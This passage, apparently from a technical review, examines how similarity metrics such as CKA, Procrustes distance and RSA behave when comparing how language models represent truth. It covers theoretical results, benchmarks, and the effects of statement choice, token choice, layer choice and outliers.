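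Neuroscientists often use a looser comparison, linear predictivity, which measures how well a regression predicts one system's activity from the other's. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams warns against confusing this with geometric similarity. A high regression score means one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means both organise the information in the same way. Regression scores also depend on direction, so a large model may predict a small one well even when the small one predicts the large one poorly.

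### Same function, different geometry

Two models that always give the same output can have dissimilar hidden states. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved this in *Not all solutions are created equal*, using networks simple enough to solve exactly. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden state h = W₁x, and the second layer multiplies h by a matrix W₂ to give the output. If an invertible linear map, such as a rotation, is applied to the hidden states, W₂ can be changed to undo it, so the output stays the same.

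Models A and C are related in this way. Multiplying A's second coordinate by 9 gives C, and if C's next layer divides that coordinate by 9, its output matches A's. The two models could therefore compute the same function even though their CKA is 0.22.

The hidden layer has even more freedom when the inputs contain information that the task doesn't require, because it can represent that information almost arbitrarily as long as W₂ cancels it out. On a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution whose hidden states form the outline of an elephant. Conversely, changing only W₂ changes the network's function but leaves every hidden state, and so every similarity score, unchanged.

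They then moved networks at random among equally good solutions and compared them using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two systems' tables of pairwise similarities. Williams notes that RSA is equivalent to CKA when it includes a centring step. For the flexible solutions, the scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function.

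Not every solution is this flexible. Braun and colleagues found that a network must adopt a geometry that reflects its task if it is to be as robust as possible to noise in its weights. Good performance on new data doesn't require this, nor does robustness to noise in the inputs. The expected error under weight noise rises with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains all the inputs, so the most robust networks have small hidden states (W₁X) and small output weights (W₂). Their hidden states therefore contain nothing irrelevant to the task, and the similarity between every pair of inputs is fixed. Training methods that favour small weights have a similar effect, which may be why independently trained networks often look alike. Braun and colleagues regard this tendency as a bias of particular training methods rather than a general principle.

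The proofs cover only linear networks, but the freedom exists in non-linear ones too. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. They then changed its weights until the hidden states for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without altering the predicted class of any training image. The result shows that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

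Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, construct a more extreme case. Two networks use the same two uncorrelated features, each of which a single unit could compute. The first network has M copies of the unit for one feature and a single copy for the other, and the second network has the reverse. Each divides its outgoing weights among the copies, so the outputs are identical. Their CKA is

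CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

which is 1 for M = 1, about 0.20 for M = 10 and about 0.02 for M = 100. A linear map still converts either network's hidden states exactly into the other's, so a probe for either feature would work equally well on both.

Yamins and Nayebi nevertheless argue that similarity between networks is close to inevitable. Their main theorems apply to networks that solve a hard task with no redundant units. If the final layers of two such networks differ only by a linear map, then, apart from rare exceptions, their earlier layers must match too, down to individual units. They infer that the choice of metric matters little for hard tasks. This is compatible with the results of Braun and colleagues, because the theorems exclude networks with duplicated units or units that feed into nothing.

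The theorems' implications for truth directions are much less clear. Nobody has established that language models are free of redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi argue that most of a model's units are probably in use, since larger models keep getting better, but they leave the measurement to future work. The result for transformers is also weaker for the residual stream, the hidden state passed from layer to layer, which is where researchers usually look for truth. Individual units must match inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, but the residual stream has to match only up to a linear map, and a linear map can turn A into C. So even if the theory holds for language models, it supports comparing their hidden states by regression or CCA more than by raw CKA.

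Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if linear CKA is close enough to 1, Procrustes alignment and linear predictivity must be high too. The reverse does not hold for linear predictivity, since their example with duplicated units has perfect linear predictivity and a CKA near zero. The guarantee is also less useful for a single label such as truth, because it concerns total variance. For example, a regression from model B to model A could explain 90% of the variance in A's hidden states and still miss truth, if truth is encoded in the other 10%.

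### Which kinds of agreement imply which

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, organised many of these comparisons into a lattice, a structure that shows which criteria are stronger than which. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For exact agreement, the main chain runs from weak to strong as follows:

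1. Each text has the same k nearest neighbours in both models.
2. Each text ranks all the others by distance in the same order.
3. All the distances between pairs of texts, taken together, come in the same order.
4. The distances are the same up to a common scale factor.
5. The distances are identical.

Linear CKA depends on the distances up to scale, so it belongs near the top, while mKNN is at the bottom. According to Shi and colleagues, this difference explains some of the dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument, the idealised models agree on all distances, but the paper's best-known evidence comes from mKNN.

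Some other criteria neither imply that two models have the same neighbours nor follow from it. One example is having the same minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the texts with the smallest total length. The order of all distances determines this tree.

Two models can put the distances between texts in the same order even when the distances themselves are very different. Suppose one model arranges 1,001 texts along a line at slightly uneven intervals, and another places them almost equally far from one another, with tiny differences that keep all the distances in the same order. Every text then has the same k nearest neighbours in both models, for every k. But the centred Gram matrix has one dominant direction in the first model and 1,000 almost equally strong directions in the second, so their CKA is about 1 / √1000, or 0.03.

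Truth may also be decodable in only one of these two models. A linear probe on the line can only split it at one point, so it fails if true and false statements alternate. In the other model, a linear probe can fit any labelling of those texts, although it might not generalise to new ones. Complete agreement about neighbours therefore doesn't establish even the weakest of the five claims.

Ordinary differences in training can produce this kind of distortion. Shi and colleagues analysed a simplified setting where two models learn which items belong together using different training objectives. With enough data and under certain assumptions, the models agree exactly on the order of all distances, but their CKA settles below 1. They also studied linear networks trained to reconstruct their inputs. Two runs from different random starting weights almost surely have a CKA below 1, however much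 data they receive, unless training includes something like weight decay, which penalises large weights. This fits with Braun and colleagues' result about small weights. But when Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions, the results contradicted several predictions.

The lattice's implications also hold only when agreement is exact. Models A and B have a CKA above 0.95, but their mKNN with k = 2 is only 0.50.

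### How well the metrics track function

Benchmarks are needed to find out how the metrics behave on networks that people actually train, because these theorems establish only what can happen. In the earliest of the main benchmarks, from 2021, Ding and colleagues tested whether similarity metrics respond to changes that matter and not to those that don't. Most of their language experiments used versions of BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018.

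In the first of two simple checks, they compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA did better, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

For the other check, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between two models with different starting weights. CKA reached that point only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the probe's accuracy had already dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached it with about 85% deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted, when accuracy was 75%. Much like truth,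 sentiment is a single label that a linear probe reads from hidden states, so this is probably the most relevant result for anyone using CKA to compare truth directions.

Ding and colleagues then turned the checks into a benchmark. They took the most accurate representation in a collection as a reference, ranked the others by their distance from it under each metric, and correlated the ranking with the differences in accuracy. One collection contained 100 copies of BERT given the same final training with different random seeds. These copies did about equally well on familiar data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts. All three metrics partly tracked this difference, even though the researchers computed them only on familiar data. When the initial training varied as well, every metric did poorly, with correlations between 0.03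 and 0.12 on a test of numerical reasoning.

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to eight metrics, 19 vision models and 20 image datasets. They trained a linear readout on each model's activations and compared the readouts' predictions, including which images each readout got wrong and which classes it confused. They checked whether models that a metric rated as similar also made similar predictions. The correlation averaged 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA.

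Yamins and Nayebi dispute what this ranking means. The collection included untrained networks, and Bo and colleagues found that Procrustes distance separates trained from untrained networks far better than CCA or linear predictivity does. A metric could therefore score well largely by separating those two groups. Yamins and Nayebi predict that among well-trained networks linear predictivity would track behaviour better than CKA, but nobody has yet tested this. Their objection is serious for comparisons of language models, which rarely include untrained ones.

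Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, instead judged a metric by whether it rates models from the same family as more alike than models from different families. They tested four metrics on 35 vision models in six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. Their main score, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread. RSA scored highest at 3.79, followed by soft matching (which pairs up individual units across models) at 3.61, Procrustes alignment at 3.20 and linear predictivity at 2.38. Among the metrics that map one model onto another, the stricter ones separated the families better.

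However, a metric that clearly separates architectures may reflect differences that have little effect on what the models do. Bo and colleagues found that the behaviour of their vision models barely differed between architectures. Their best behavioural measure had a d′ of 0.61 for telling architectures apart, while even the worst reached 1.68 for telling trained networks from untrained ones.

| Benchmark | Models | What the metric should track | Best | Worst |
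|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, layers and seeds | BERT | probe accuracy on two tasks | CKA, 0.88 and 0.91 | PWCCA, 0.76 and 0.83 |
| Ding and colleagues, deleted components | BERT | sentiment probe accuracy | PWCCA, 0.87 | CKA, 0.75 |
| Ding and colleagues, final training | BERT | accuracy on unfamiliar data | PWCCA, 0.57 | CKA, 0.46 |
| Bo and colleagues | vision | predictions of linear readouts | Procrustes, 0.70 | CCA, 0.22 |
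| Wu and colleagues | vision | model family | RSA, d′ 3.79 | linear predictivity, d′ 2.38 |

The rankings differ mostly because the benchmarks test different things. CKA gives little weight to small principal components, which is useful for disregarding random variation between training runs but a problem when those components contain the label of interest. Procrustes distance is a reasonable compromise, and it was close to the best metric in all three BERT benchmarks in the table. Rankings also depend on the type of model. In *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark covering graph, language and vision models, no metric was consistently best. Linear CKA came first for language, while Jaccard similarity, a relative of mKNN, did particularly well for vision.

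A result presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 points to a difference that all the leading metrics can miss. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small image networks on MNIST, 20 in the usual way and 20 with an extra penalty that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They then measured how similar each group was to the ordinary networks:

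| Metric | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last score changed significantly. It treats each unit as a point whose position depends on which images activate it, and compares how the points are arranged. The specialised networks also relied on more separate pathways for each digit, and were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred images (28% against 32%).

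This is a limited criticism of CKA and Procrustes distance, which are designed to be unaffected by rotation. A rotation mixes the units together, so neither metric could be expected to reflect how individual units specialise. Two models can share a linearly decodable truth direction however they distribute it over their units. The result matters more for the claim that the direction has the same effect on output in both models, because that effect depends on the pathways that use the direction. Bertram and colleagues showed that those pathways can differ between networks with nearly identical similarity scores.

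Most of this evidence comes from vision models. The most detailed language results come from BERT, which is much smaller than current models and was trained to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. None of these benchmarks tested whether a metric tracks agreement about truth. Ding and colleagues' procedure would be easy to adapt by replacing the sentiment probe with a truth probe and BERT with a set of current models.

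Williams sensibly recommends reporting several metrics, since each captures a different aspect of the comparison. But this doesn't solve the problem for truth, because CKA and CCA both average over all possible ways of labelling the texts. Harvey and colleagues suggest exploring averages over other sets of labels, which could in principle give more weight to truth and related labels.

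## Choosing the statements, tokens and layers

A similarity score describes two models on one set of texts, and the same models can score very differently on another set. Models A and B from the Paris example have a CKA of 0.988 on all four statements, but exactly 1 on the two affirmative statements, where their hidden states are identical. A researcher who tested only affirmative statements would conclude that A and B encode truth identically, although A's truth direction gives the wrong answers in B on statements containing "not".

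### Topics, negation and balance

Adding topics usually raises the score. Suppose we add four statements of the same form about chemistry, and each model gains a third coordinate that is 10 for the Paris statements and −10 for the chemistry ones. The CKA between A and B rises from 0.988 to 0.9999. The CKA between A and C, which share a truth direction but scale it differently, rises from 0.22 to 0.78. The models still represent truth as they did before, and the scores rise because all the models separate the Paris statements from the chemistry ones.

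*Dogs aren't Cars* describes this effect in vision models. When the images span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether two models separate the categories, and the lowest-capacity models aligned most closely. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed the category structure and exposed disagreements between architectures. The equivalent for truth is a set of statements on one topic, all in the same sentence form. Scoring several such sets separately is more informative than pooling them into one score.

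The balance of true and false statements also affects how much truth contributes to the similarity score. If a fraction q of the statements are true, the variance due to truth is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 when 90% of the statements are true. CKA multiplies the variances of the two models, so at 90% truth's contribution to the numerator is (0.09 / 0.25)², or about 13% of its value for an even split.

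An even split between true and false overall is not enough if truth correlates with something else, such as the type of question. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) illustrates this with Pythia, a family of open models. In a space shared by five models, a question's nearest neighbour had the same label (whether Pythia answered correctly) 89.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. But Pythia had answered none of the 24 arithmetic questions correctly and 21 of the 24 factual ones, so separating arithmetic from factual questions was enough to produce a high score. Among the factual questions alone, the figure was 83.3% against a chance level of 77.3%, not a significant difference, though with only three wrong answers this test could easily have missed a real signal.

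### How well scores carry over between datasets

The most systematic evidence comes from vision. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and checked whether the pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity had consistent scores across datasets, while those in the middle varied most. The training objective affected consistency more than architecture or size did, and models trained without labels were the most consistent. Models with similar representations also tended to perform similarly on datasets from a single domain, but this relationship was much less reliable on other datasets.

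The ranking of model pairs by similarity may carry over to new data better than the scores do. Klabunde and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which inputs from a different distribution significantly changed both CKA and Procrustes scores, but the scores on familiar and unfamiliar data still correlated. A claim that two models have a CKA of 0.8 is therefore less likely to hold on new data than a claim that one pair of models is more similar than another.

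There is less evidence for language models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 language models on encyclopedia text, two sets of mathematics problems and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Similarity scores on encyclopedia text agreed relatively poorly with those on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found a more stable pattern in the CKA between the layers of a single model, which looks much the same on different datasets. But this finding only covers similarity within a model, and the pattern differed between models even on the same data.

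In *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, Kim and Lee (2026) compared how 50 models from six families represent correct answers on three exam-style benchmarks: MMLU (many academic subjects), MedQA (medicine) and AGIEval (human admission and licensing exams). For each model and benchmark, they extracted the few directions that a linear classifier uses to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They compared the subspaces spanned by these directions using a cosine that does not depend on the models' coordinates. On the same benchmark, the cosine was up to 0.87 even between unrelated architectures, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces from different benchmarks were nearly perpendicular, although they overlapped somewhat when the benchmarks demanded similar skills.

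The directions therefore depended more on the benchmark than on the model. This is good evidence that models share something about how they tell right answers from wrong ones, but what they share may be specific to each benchmark. The result fits what Azizian and colleagues found within a single model. It also fits *The Confidence Manifold*, where the correctness directions learned from TruthfulQA and from HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, had an absolute cosine of only 0.08. Kim and Lee did not test simple true and false statements, and 0.87 is their highest value, not a typical one.

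### Similarity on problems that models get wrong

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that the models it tested were more alike on problems they failed than on problems they solved, the opposite of what one might expect if models became alike by converging on the truth. The study ran 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems. It took 200 problems each from GSM8K, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (a science exam) and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. The main results are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models, using linear CKA on the last token of the prompt.

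| What they compared | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that 0 to 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that 10 to 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Problems that both models in a pair got wrong | 0.959 |
| Problems that only one of them got right | 0.935 |
| Problems that both got right | 0.897 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
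| Trained models | 0.612 |

The difference between hard and easy problems was similar when they added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters (0.901 against 0.839). It was larger in four base models, which had not been instruction-tuned (0.962 against 0.827). Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard problem, which makes their hidden states less distinctive. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, but this is only a correlation.

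The size of the CKA values means little, because the groups contained only 201 hard and 224 easy problems, while models such as Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B have widths above 3,000. The usual formula for CKA, which Usama and Chang give, is biased upwards when there are far fewer texts than dimensions. For 200 texts, two tables of pure noise with these two models' widths would score about 0.94. Real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, which reduces the bias by an amount that can differ between hard and easy problems. The bias also grows as the number of texts shrinks, so it can differ across the "both right" and "both wrong" groups, whose sizes vary from pair to pair.

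The ordering is more credible than the values, because nearest-neighbour overlap, which is much less prone to this bias, was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). But the mix of subjects may explain part of the gap. Within single datasets, CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 for ARC-Challenge, 0.084 for TruthfulQA and 0.007 for HellaSwag, and lower by 0.122 for GSM8K. These four differences average 0.02, compared with 0.067 for the pooled data. Usama and Chang argue that mathematics is an exception because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, but acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

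The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is harder to interpret. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe first predicted better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones, so 0.274 can't be typical of deep layers. The drop may result more from how they divided and paired the layers than from the models suddenly diverging.

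The comparison with untrained models is a more serious challenge to claims of convergence. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the measured similarity comes from the architecture, and that training makes models less alike. With 800 problems, noise of the same two widths would have a CKA score of about 0.81, so bias could account for much of the untrained models' score of 0.864. However, untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours than trained ones (0.592 against 0.435), which bias in CKA does not explain. An untrained network still mixes the tokens it receives, so texts with similar wording can end up with similar hidden states.

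Usama and Chang also trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, then tested the probe on another model, where it was right 66% of the time. Shuffling the labels gave 55%, but always guessing the more common label would have given 62.9%, so the probe gained only about 3 percentage points. It beat that baseline in 78 of 91 model pairs, which suggests a real but weak signal. The signal may not concern truth, since a probe that recognised difficult subjects would also predict errors, as in the Pythia example. The method description also doesn't explain how a probe trained on hidden states of one width could be applied to those of another.

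Finally, Usama and Chang removed the directions that best predict correctness from the hidden states. This changed only 1.5% of answers, but the test used just the five problems that all 14 models had solved. A larger test, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, changed 5.5% of answers on average and between 3% and 7% in individual models. They infer that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. They may be right, but they may also have failed to find the right directions, since a correctness probe this weak probably wouldn't find everything a model uses to choose its answer.

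### Last token, average or generated text

Studies of truth directions usually use a statement's last token. Averaging over all the tokens would dilute the truth signal, because a model can't represent whether "The city of Paris is in France" is true until it reaches "France".

Averages also depend on length. Averaging partly cancels random differences between tokens, and the remaining variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so a 16-token average has half the random variation of a 4-token one. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) warns that longer texts can look more similar for this reason alone. If true statements are longer than false ones, or negated statements longer than affirmative ones, an effect of length can be mistaken for an effect of meaning. The average should also exclude the first token, whose activations are often abnormally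 large.

Averaging works better over text the model generates than over the prompt. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in each of 1,024 image captions. They compared its hidden states with those of a vision model that had processed the images. The CKA was 0.410 for the average over 128 generated tokens and 0.184 for the average over the prompt. Inserting the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer sharply increased the similarity, although the phrase contains no information about the image.

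The "truth" in that title refers to matching the images, and the experiment did not test true and false statements. Generated text also complicates comparisons between language models, because each model writes something different and row 17 of the two activation matrices no longer belongs to the same text. Wang and colleagues found that the source of the text can affect similarity. When Qwen3 processed text written by another model, OLMo3, the similarity to the images rose at first as they averaged over more tokens, then fell. OLMo3's text contained errors, such as placing a Dublin power station in Canada.

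Instruction-tuned models normally receive text inside a chat template, a fixed format with markers for who is speaking, so the last token is often one of these markers instead of the statement's full stop. Usama and Chang tried three styles of prompt: a direct question, an instruction to reason step by step, and a question preceded by three examples. Hard problems had the higher CKA under all three. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, but it doesn't test the effect of the template. For truth directions, wording can matter a great deal, as Poulis and colleagues found when they added a short question before each statement. The safest approach is to give both models the bare statement, repeat the comparison with each model's template, and report both scores.

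An unsuitable token can make the score meaningless. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, where a model has looked up its tokens but not yet combined them. They attribute this to the models' different vocabularies, but the choice of token may explain it more simply. At that layer, the last token's state depends only on that token, so if every prompt ends with the same token, all rows of the activation matrix are identical. Centring turns them into zeros, and CKA becomes zero divided by zero.

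### Which layers to compare

Two models with 32 and 42 layers have 1,344 pairs of layers, and the final score depends heavily on how researchers summarise the scores for those pairs. Potter and colleagues compared Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B on encyclopedia text. The average CKA over all pairs of layers was 0.106. When they instead matched each layer with its most similar counterpart in the other model, the average was 0.288. The average over all pairs is also hard to interpret because even comparing a model with itself does not give a perfect score. The highest value Potter and colleagues found was 0.92, for Microsoft's Phi-4 compared with itself.

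A common alternative is to compare layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) supports this as a rough rule. Layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, both about 95% of the way through their models, produced similar nearest neighbours. But layer 10 of the Llama model (31% of the way through) also resembled layer 20 of the Gemma model (48%).

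A mismatch of this size could matter for truth, because the truth direction in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reverses under negation. Comparing an early layer of one model with a later layer of another could therefore make the models seem to represent truth differently when only the depth of the layers differs. The best layer also depends on the token. Wang and colleagues found that middle layers matched the images best for prompt tokens, but late layers were among the best for generated tokens.

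It makes sense to choose each model's layer using only that model, for example by taking the layer where its probe does best on held-out affirmative and negated statements. Picking the pair of layers with the highest cross-model score inflates the result, even for unrelated models. Showing the scores for all pairs of layers shows readers how much the choice matters.

### Removing the similarity of the inputs

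Two networks can also look alike simply because they process the same inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using the first layer of an image classifier and 20 images. They made two random networks by adding a lot of noise to every weight of a trained one, and these had a CKA of 0.99. The trained network and a copy trained further on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95. Images with similar pixels produced similar activations in every network, whatever the network had learned.

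Their correction subtracts the part of each model's Gram matrix K that the similarity of the inputs can explain:

K′ = K − αK₀, with α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

K₀ is the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, and ⟨K, K₀⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. This choice of α minimizes the remainder. After removing any negative eigenvalues from K′, one computes CKA as usual. As expected, the random networks then scored lower (0.43) than the related trained ones (0.72).

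In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked how often two trained networks were more similar than random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all the trained pairs were more similar under corrected CKA, but none or 28% were under ordinary CKA, depending on how they had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% were under either version. The correction therefore helps most in early layers, but truth directions that also work for negated statements tend to appear later.

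With text, researchers must also choose what K₀ contains. One option is word counts. In the four Paris statements, only "not", "France" and "Japan" vary, and correcting for them changes the CKA between models A and B from 0.988 to 0.990, which is no improvement. This happens because α is a single number for the whole matrix. Removing polarity completely would take an α of 36. But the country accounts for most of the variation in the word counts and little or none of the variation in the hidden states, so the best-fitting α is only 7.2 for A and 8.8 for B, which leaves most of the polarity in place. If K₀ records only whether a statement contains "not", CKA falls to 0 for A and B, which disagree about truth, and rises to 1 for A and C, which agree. The method is useful when researchers already know which property of the text they need to remove.

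### What the wording alone predicts

Probes need a similar check, since two models may both have excellent truth probes because the wording gives the answer away. The accuracy of Garg's wording-only classifier, which Garg calls a floor, measures how much the wording reveals. These are the floors for the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used, where chance is about 0.50:

| Statements | Accuracy from wording alone |
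|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.46 |
| The same, negated | 0.45 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.65 |
| The same, negated | 0.49 |
| One number is larger than another | 0.99 |
| One number is smaller than another | 0.97 |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | 0.56 |
| Two city statements joined by "or" | 0.53 |
| Facts about companies | 0.53 |
| Common claims | 0.62 |
| Facts from the CounterFact dataset | 0.53 |

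A probe's score then means something only in relation to the floor. Garg divides the probe's gain over the floor by the largest possible gain:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

A probe with 97% accuracy on the city statements would have learned a great deal that the wording doesn't reveal. On the "larger than" statements, a classifier could exceed that accuracy using the wording alone, because a statement that begins with a large number and continues "is larger than" is usually true. Two models that agree on these statements may therefore share only a representation of the first number.

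The floor is also useful for tests on a second dataset. Garg trained the classifier on city statements and their negations and tested it on negated translations, where it scored 0.50. The published probes, trained on the same data, scored 0.96 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 0.99 in the 70-billion-parameter version, so the simple wording patterns the classifier uses can't explain the probes' transfer.

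Some floors are far below chance. A classifier trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" got every statement wrong, because the cues it had learned now indicated the opposite label. The published probes scored 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger one, so the smaller model's probe had probably learned much the same cues. The classifier scored 0.35 when trained on affirmative city statements and tested on negated ones, because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries whose labels flip when "not" appears. On these datasets the probes scored 0.75 in the smaller model and 0.37 in the larger one, so a comparison of the two models could favour either one, depending on which pair of datasets a researcher chose.

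A low floor rules out only the cues that the classifier could learn, and Garg notes that a stronger classifier could raise the floor. Word counts also don't capture which cities and countries people usually mention together, so a probe that detects plausible wording could still beat the floor. Researchers therefore need negated statements even when the floor is at chance.

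## Outliers and dominant directions

A similarity score can depend almost entirely on a few numbers in the activation matrices, even with well-chosen statements, tokens and layers. The cause can be a dominant direction, along which the texts' hidden states vary far more than along any other, or an outlier, a single text whose hidden state lies far from the rest. Both tend to occur in language models, and a remedy for one often has no effect on the other.

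### How truth's share of the variance affects the score

Suppose that in each of two models, truth accounts for a share ε of the variance, and k nuisance directions, such as topic or sentence length, divide the rest equally. The models agree perfectly on the nuisance directions, but their truth directions are uncorrelated. If we scale each model's total variance to 1, XᵀY has k singular values of (1 − ε)/k, and truth adds a 0. CKA sums the squares of these values and divides by the same sum for a model compared with itself:

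CKA = ((1 − ε)²/k) / ((1 − ε)²/k + ε²)

Procrustes similarity sums the values without squaring them, so it equals 1 − ε for any number of nuisance directions. If the models share only the truth direction, the numerator of CKA is ε² and Procrustes similarity is ε.

| Truth's share (ε) | Nuisance directions (k) | All but truth shared: CKA | Procrustes | Only truth shared: CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
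| 0.10 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.948 | 0.95 | 0.052 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The top row describes models A and B from the Paris example. When truth has 5% of the variance and one nuisance direction has the rest, complete disagreement about truth lowers CKA by only 0.003, and perfect agreement about nothing but truth raises it from 0 to 0.003. With 19 nuisance directions, all 20 directions have equal variance and both metrics give 0.95. CKA is therefore more sensitive to truth than Procrustes similarity only if truth varies more than a typical nuisance direction. This also explains why Ding and colleagues could delete most of BERT's principal components before CKA changed noticeably.

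Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the same square-versus-linear difference and tested its consequences on recordings from monkeys' brains. They gradually adjusted random noise to maximise its similarity to the recordings, and checked during the process whether a decoder could read task information from the adjusted data, such as whether the animal was attending to colour or motion. On one dataset, CKA came close to 1 while the decoder still did worse than on the real recordings. Optimising for CKA captured the largest principal component early and smaller ones only at very high scores, whereas optimising for Procrustes similarity captured the smaller ones much sooner. However, what counted as a good Procrustes score also depended on the dataset. On their rescaled angular version, 0.5 might be good for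 one dataset, while another required more than 0.8.

### How a single text can change the score

Suppose two models of width 10 produce unrelated hidden states, all of length 1, for the same 1,000 texts. Their CKA is about 0.01. If one text's hidden state instead has length 100 in both models, CKA rises to about 0.98 and Procrustes similarity rises from about 0.08 to 0.92, although the hidden states for the other 999 texts are still unrelated between the models. The long hidden state's inner product with itself is 10,000 in each model. CKA multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry and sums the products, so this one entry contributes about 100 million to the sum, far more than all the others combined. This happens even if the long hidden state points in different directions in the two models.

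The opposite can also happen. Two models can have identical hidden states for every text but one and still get a CKA close to 0. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this for two copies of the same activation matrix. If a fraction ρ of the texts in one copy moves further and further in the same direction, linear CKA between the copies approaches

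ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √D

Here m is the average centred hidden state of those texts before the move, and s is the average squared length of all the centred hidden states. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. It measures the effective number of directions over which the variance is spread, and is 1 if one direction carries all of it. For one text among 1,000 whose centred hidden state has squared length s, with D = 25, the limit is 1/999 × 1 × 5, or about 0.005.

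Such a move need not affect what a network does, because the next layer may not use that direction. Davari and colleagues showed this with the last hidden layer of an image classifier, using 10,000 images. They moved one class in a direction that did not cross any class boundary. CKA quickly fell to 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving just one image also lowered CKA, but only when it moved relatively far. In a test with two artificial clusters of points, moving one cluster reduced both linear CKA and a common kernel version to below 0.2. CKA with a very narrow kernel did not change, but such kernels reflect only very local relationships.

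The same could happen with truth. If one model's representations of chemistry statements are moved further from the rest, in a direction perpendicular to the truth direction, CKA can drop sharply even though every statement keeps the same score on the truth probe.

Davari and colleagues also retrained networks to produce chosen CKA scores between layers while keeping the outputs nearly the same. They made all the layers of one network look alike under CKA with only a slight loss of accuracy, and made the grids of scores for other networks form comical pictures. In one retrained network, part of a single class had moved away from the other images, as in the theorem, although nothing in the training specified that it should.

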